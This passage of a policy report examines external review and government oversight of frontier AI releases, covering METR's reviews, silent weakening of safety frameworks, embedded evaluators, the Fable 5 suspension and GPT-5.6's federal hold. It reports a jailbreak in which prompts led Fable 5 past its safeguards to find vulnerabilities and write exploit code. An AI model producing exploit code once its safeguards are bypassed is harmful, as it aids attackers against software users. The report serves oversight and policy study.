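| Better ways to draw out the model's capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Further information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counts nine, and the difference might be due to one urgent recommendation that METR called partially addressed. An appendix to the model card, OpenAI's public document on the model, lists the recommendations OpenAI implemented and those it did not adopt. Such a list makes it much easier to see what a review achieved.

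Some of the changes mattered for the result. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures how well a model finds errors in laboratory procedures, so a model's score on it could decide whether the model counted as High. METR asked for further checks on this test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected the test and reran all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, which made the simulated attacker stronger.

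The remaining dispute was over when to call a model High. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI first said that it judged the question as a whole, taking into account test results, threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the results fell below the thresholds set in advance.

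METR's review came early enough to change the experiments, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received the recommendations. In that respect it was more useful than the reviews of Anthropic's reports, which came after release. But METR had no part in OpenAI's later decision to release the weights, which could not be reversed.

### Who controls the reviewer's text

All of these reviews took place under non-disclosure agreements, and the developer read each one before publication. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping reviewers from revealing trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the terms went further than that.

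| METR's text | Developer's power over it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI's review and approval | METR removed details of the assurance checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context on an interim report |
| gpt-oss method, 2025 | OpenAI's review and approval | METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft |
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Anthropic's review before publication | Nothing |
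| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Anthropic could redact the text or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research section, 2026 | Anthropic could redact the text or veto publication | Nothing |

METR says none of these changes affected its conclusions. The gpt-oss edit is still awkward, because the comparison left out concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear danger criteria, the main point still in dispute. OpenAI's reason for the omission was that it treats pre-release drafts as confidential.

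For a later evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Sato, who wrote about the GPT-5 evaluation for METR, thought such review was reasonable for a public document not intended as robust oversight. That is a fair defence, but it also means readers should give these documents limited weight as oversight.

A developer's veto over publication can affect a review even if it is never used, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the text in advance. Anthropic reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the work, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

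### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic began external reviews as an experiment and has since written them into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, replacing this approach with public goals and regular Risk Reports.

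Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says the company aims to submit its Risk Reports to credible, independent outsiders. For models that reach the threshold for automated research, however, at least one outside party must review the report, and that party should be expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested.

A model can reach this threshold in two ways. It may be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Or the pace of AI progress may double, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. The second route covers the danger METR thought the February report had missed, a large acceleration without full automation.

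The policy also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers since version 3.2, in April 2026. This partly answers the complaint that developers pick their own reviewers, but the Trust has to use the power. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and thought it should next time.

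Reviewers of a risk report do not necessarily check whether the company is following the rest of its policy. Anthropic's policy calls for a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that the company failed to publish this discussion when the policy required it, and argues that launch partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. Under a voluntary policy, nobody outside the company is responsible for ruling on such a complaint.

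Anthropic does not defend this arrangement as ideal, and its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

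### Revising the standard instead of the model

A reviewer normally judges a model against the developer's own framework, so a developer whose model falls short can pass either by improving the model or its safeguards or by changing the framework. Changing the framework may be reasonable if the old rule was mistaken, but outsiders need to be able to see that it was changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that someone who reads only a company's own account of a revision to its safety framework often wouldn't learn of important changes. The study gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions from the seven that had published more than one. It followed 710 commitments across twelve revisions and checked each important change against the company's account.

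For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of what it changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 important changes. The accounts failed to identify 64% of them under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient standard that gives credit for naming the general kind of commitment that changed. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which had published no account of its changes.

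Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, companies left 70% of the weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

Two of Zhu's examples bear on release reviews. Google DeepMind once set a danger threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research relative to 2020–2024, and gave a doubling of the pace as an example. The revised text drops the example and refers only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reviewer would find it much harder to show that a model had crossed the new threshold. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its policy left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve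 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

Anthropic published marked-up copies, which show every edit, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. The company's account of that revision failed to identify 58 of its 86 important changes on the strict standard and 27 on the lenient one. The account explained at length why Anthropic had loosened commitments that it had been prepared to keep alone, but did not list them.

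These percentages are less certain than they look, because Zhu designed the coding rules and made the final decisions, while Claude models did much of the first coding and all of the independent re-coding. The models' coding often differed from the study's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the strict figure is less certain. The finding that most changes were weakenings was more consistent when different models did the coding. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose, and the people who write a summary may just describe what they are proudest of.

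*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier comparison, also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Zhu proposes that developers list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. In the meantime, external reviewers could adopt the simpler rule of stating which version of the framework they used and, if the developer changes it during the review, reporting the result under both versions.

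### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised a closer form of review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators and committed his company to accepting them whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

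A promise to let evaluators in says little about what they may do there. Besides independence from the developer, the letter asks for four things:

- Several organisations with different expertise, free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Openness about methods, findings, access and terms, with direct contact with the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property.
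- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering finding.
- Access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

METR's experience shows why these terms matter. METR had only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up messages to the five survey respondents, and it spoke to one employee about the pilot report. An evaluator with a senior employee's access could have read the messages themselves and spoken to many employees. The limits on redaction would also rule out the general veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews in 2026.

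The AI Evaluator Forum has turned its ideas into a standard, AEF-1, and the letter cites early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, another evaluation organisation. OpenAI has picked its four embedded evaluators. For a review of this kind, though, the contract matters more than the appointment, because it determines what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish without permission, and what happens if the company ends the arrangement early. Aswad (2026) asked in October, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

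On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies made a more formal promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Unlike an embedded evaluator, an auditor would normally check whether the company's controls work as described and need not study the model itself. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the auditor no legal power to hold back a model.

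The AI Evaluator Forum does not ask for evaluators to have the power to approve releases. Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator could learn of a danger early, take it straight to the board and later tell the public, any of which might persuade a company to wait. But the evaluator would still be an adviser, and the company would make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies' policies did not make clear who within the company had the final decision or a veto.

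California may go further than the voluntary promises. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that the state's governor had appointed a group of experts to advise in November on whether the law should require embedded evaluators. Conflicts of interest were among the problems the state was trying to resolve.

### Who pays

The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluation organisations are small enough that losing one developer's contract could threaten their survival. Evaluators' staff may also hold shares in a company where they used to work, or hope for a job at the one they are assessing. Even an honest evaluator may give the client the benefit of the doubt more often than it should.

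In financial auditing, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence condition would bar reviewers from such side business with developers, but it would still allow an ordinary fee for the review. The developer could also decline to renew the contract after a harsh report.

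Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common fund, rather than the developer, choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Each large developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, which they estimated in 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Evaluators who worked with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period.

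Paying evaluators from an independent fund would remove the threat of a lost fee, but the developer would still control access to its models, staff and records. A company that disliked an evaluator could answer questions slowly or supply a poor test version, leaving the evaluator with little to report. Evaluators would therefore also need firm rights of access. Rotating evaluators has a drawback too, because a newcomer would need time to learn how the company works, whereas METR's later reviews of Anthropic drew on what it had learned in earlier ones.

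### When the developer stops itself

Developers sometimes hold back their own models. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, Scripps News reported. The company also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and assigned technical staff to safety and security during the extra six weeks. It would wait 14 days before using newly trained models in research on future models.

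Amodei said that no particular safety or security risk caused the six-week delay, and he described the delays as costly. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only days before, so it also had to answer to investors.

The pause shows that a developer can choose caution without an outsider's order, but Anthropic's management could also reverse it without asking an evaluator. Amodei did not think such decisions were enough. In the same essay, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third-party organisations, and for stronger risk assessments of models that companies use internally.

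## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn by government order, repaired and released again

Five months before that pause, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made promises about later releases. The government had the power to approve and the developer could revise, but nobody published the standard that the revised model had to meet.

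### Release and suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its safeguards as the strongest the company had applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

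Before the release, the American government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic also claimed to have had explicit government approval to release Fable 5.

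On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

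### How an export control stopped all use

The order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. American export rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. The restriction therefore applied to foreign nationals living in America, including those employed by Anthropic.

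Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A partial ban would have been even harder to apply to business customers, whose software often sends requests to a model on behalf of staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

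According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

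It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as exporting it, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds one possible reply from Commerce unconvincing. Commerce might argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees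 in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Even if the order was lawful, an export control was a poor fit for the problem, because it restricts access by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak.

The order let the government act quickly and put pressure on developers. Lutnick issued it within a day of Amazon's warning. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Developers may therefore feel compelled to follow it.

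### How serious was the flaw?

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if the government recalled models over flaws like this.

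Several security specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

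The government was more worried about the abilities the safeguards were meant to block, and about how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, made its case in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

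Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Some weeks earlier, they had threatened it with export controls because, according to the White House, a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best published evidence on the flaw, and it makes the order look out of proportion to what Amazon had demonstrated. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials also needed to know what the same technique could make Fable 5 do on a harder target, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement includes no results from harder targets.

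Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but its later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development. The safeguards probably failed, even if the failure did little harm.

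The charge that Anthropic refused to repair the model is harder to judge. Anthropic had less than a day between Amazon's warning and the order, probably too little time to build and test a new classifier. But it could have paused access while it investigated, as officials wanted.

### The return, and how long it took

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Capacity (2026) put the list at about 100 American government agencies and companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter granting this access, in which Lutnick reserved the right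 to change the list at any time.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before the public version, Fable 5, which still needed clearance from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. This makes some sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model, since a known operator of critical infrastructure poses less risk than an anonymous member of the public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

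News reports give different lengths for the episode, mostly because they count to different events or round the number.

| Counting from 12 June to | Days |
|---|---|
| Approval of Mythos 5's limited return, 26 June | 14 |
| Withdrawal of the export controls, 30 June | 18 |
| Fable 5's return to users, 1 July | 19 |

Spencer Fane gives 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, which fits Mythos 5 but is too short for Fable 5. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds 19 days up to "three weeks".

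### The repair and the evidence for it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The announcement does not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or how the classifier performs when an attacker rewords the prompt. As with the repaired classifier in the Kestrel example, a high score against one known attack is weak evidence of performance against the next. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but does not say how many more.

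The repair may also have changed less than it appears. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, a user who repeats Amazon's experiment could get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier would then matter mainly on harder problems, where Fable 5 could do more than Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no figures for those problems.

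US CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and that such assessments were CAISI's job. CAISI may have assessed the old safeguards only after the order, or officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. The public can't tell, because it has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

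### What Anthropic promised for later releases

Besides the repair, the settlement included three commitments by Anthropic, listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it would give government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and provide computing power for government testing and research.

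The promise to share repaired safeguards addresses a weakness in earlier voluntary testing, where UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. But Anthropic did not say how long officials would have with a new model, or that it would wait for their agreement before release. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government first, so the two sides may have understood the arrangement differently.

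### Rejection, demand for repair, or both

The order worked as a rejection, since it took both models out of use and set no date or conditions for their return. But officials described it as a demand for repair. Sacks said the day after the order that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and the two sides then held daily talks. In practice, Anthropic went through a review that began with a recall and allowed it to revise the models.

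Nobody published a standard for passing the review. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (the risk that they would reach the wrong users). He did not say how BIS had measured those risks or what level it would accept.

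The final terms don't match that reason very well. The order restricted foreign access, but foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The classifier presumably made that access more acceptable, and Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much.

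Lutnick, rather than the testers, declared the model approved, writing on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. His letter also let Commerce restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for restoring them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

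On the published evidence, the order looks more like a false rejection than a justified recall. Other models could do what Amazon had shown, and most of the outside specialists who spoke publicly thought the danger was small. The government may have had better evidence than it released. Even so, developers couldn't learn from this case which flaws would trigger an order or how good a repair would have to be. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

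### What the suspension cost users

Customers lost the models without warning. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available, but a business that had built Fable 5 into its software had to find and redirect every call to the model. Companies that switched also had to check that the substitute met their own rules and their promises to customers. Cyber defenders in allied countries lost Mythos 5 as well, and the approval of 26 June restored it only to organisations on the American list.

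Many contracts offered no good remedy for the 18-day interruption. Spencer Fane explains that service credits usually cover short outages, while much longer ones may let a customer end the contract, and this one fell between the two. It advises customers to negotiate terms for government-ordered shutdowns, including notice, reduced fees and help with moving to another model. When Fable 5 returned, programmers had to tolerate the extra false alarms from the new classifier.

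### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 was released again, it published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
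|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target the technique works on | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs little skill or few attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

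The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell shortly before that would have given attackers something new, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

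Under this rule, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything described in the report. The draft therefore incorporates Anthropic's main argument from June. That argument is reasonable because blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can use another. But the rule becomes more lenient as models improve. Once one developer has released a dangerous capability, a jailbreak that exposes the same capability in a rival's model may be rated CJS-0, even though both models should have blocked it.

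The result also depends on who does the scoring. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about the capability gain itself, and they couldn't have settled that with a formula unless both accepted the same tests. Anthropic had already run its comparison with other models, so an independent assessor could have repeated it during the talks.

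## GPT-5.6 and the American federal review

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers of the most capable models could voluntarily show them to the government before release. The administration soon went further with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to open to everyone on 26 June. At the administration's request, OpenAI instead gave the model to about 20 approved partners that day and released it to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the American government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

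### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the release of frontier models in one short section concerned with hacking. Three agencies had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

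The benchmark tests models' cyber capabilities and has a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had allowed 90 days of access. According to Axios, infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the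 order for weeks.

The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the public one, which is when the government held GPT-5.6.

The order also does not specify what officials should do after examining a model. They don't have to reach a verdict or report their findings to the developer, and the developer doesn't have to fix anything. Just Security noted that the order doesn't state the purpose of the access either. One plausible purpose is defence, because another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, and a model that is good at finding flaws would help with that. If officials mainly want a month's head start on attackers, they don't need the developer to change the model.

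The section's final clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without breaching the order's wording. A developer also couldn't enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

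Critics objected early to the NSA's role. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on coverage. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology think tank Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't refuse the label. The order's wording supports him, but the label carries no duties under the order, and the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help.

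The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that reviewers would miss dangerous models if major developers did not take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short. It also warned that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details about models.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and the White House had already seen what the model could do. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The request to limit the release came from the White House's cyber and science policy offices.

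The source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the strongest. OpenAI's own results lend some support to the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below Critical, the top level in its framework, and treated all three models as High.

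Officials had no finished procedure for such a model, since the deadline for the framework was still five weeks away. OpenAI agreed to the hold as a short-term step but argued that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. Altman told his staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came almost exactly when he had hoped.

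### The twenty partners

Quartz (2026) reported that Altman also told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI sent names to the government, received feedback on them, and expected to extend the list the following week.

OpenAI's public statement was vaguer, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean only that OpenAI told officials who had the model, but Altman's message to staff supports the stronger account that officials chose who got access. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* also supports it, reporting that the government had approved each name individually.

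Joint selection is consistent with the order, which invites developers and the government to choose early users together. The order also ties early access to two aims, secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. But *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the partners' names nor what kinds of organisation they were. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the partners served either aim, as power companies might, or were simply OpenAI's biggest customers.

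### What changed during the hold

By 26 June OpenAI had already tested the safeguards heavily. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. Expert staff and outside testers also attacked the safeguards. Sol and Terra had new classifiers that monitored the model's internal activity as it wrote and could stop an unsafe answer. In riskier cases, a larger model could review the conversation before the user saw the reply.

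OpenAI planned to keep testing during the preview. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would have two more weeks, and that feedback from partners would help OpenAI reduce the number of harmless requests its safeguards blocked. Meanwhile, US CAISI ran additional tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July. Word of the government's agreement came on 7 July, and late that night OpenAI announced the public launch and began widening the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

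Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that, by Altman's account, federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He also called the government's technical abilities "impressive", though he probably had an incentive to praise the reviewers because OpenAI had another model on the way.

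OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the public release, keeps the preview card's risk ratings. Its change log lists edits to the document, which don't necessarily reflect changes to the product. The table compares the start and end of the hold.

| | Limited preview, 26 June | Public release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 20 approved partners | The public |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | High for cyber and for biological and chemical risk; below High for AI self-improvement | The same |
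| Government testing | Officials had previewed the model's capabilities | CAISI had run additional tests |
| Safeguards | In place, with testing still under way | Altman reports "many changes" from the talks, without details |

The hold changed who could use the model and when. It probably changed the safeguards too, since OpenAI had set the time aside partly to find and fix weaknesses. But Altman's phrase would also cover a change to the rollout plan, or a classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests, which does nothing to stop an attacker. Nothing he said suggests that OpenAI retrained the model, and thirteen days would have been little time to retrain it and test the result.

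A report from CAISI could have settled the question, but De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If that is right, outsiders have to take the developer's word for the repairs, as they did with ChatGPT Agent.

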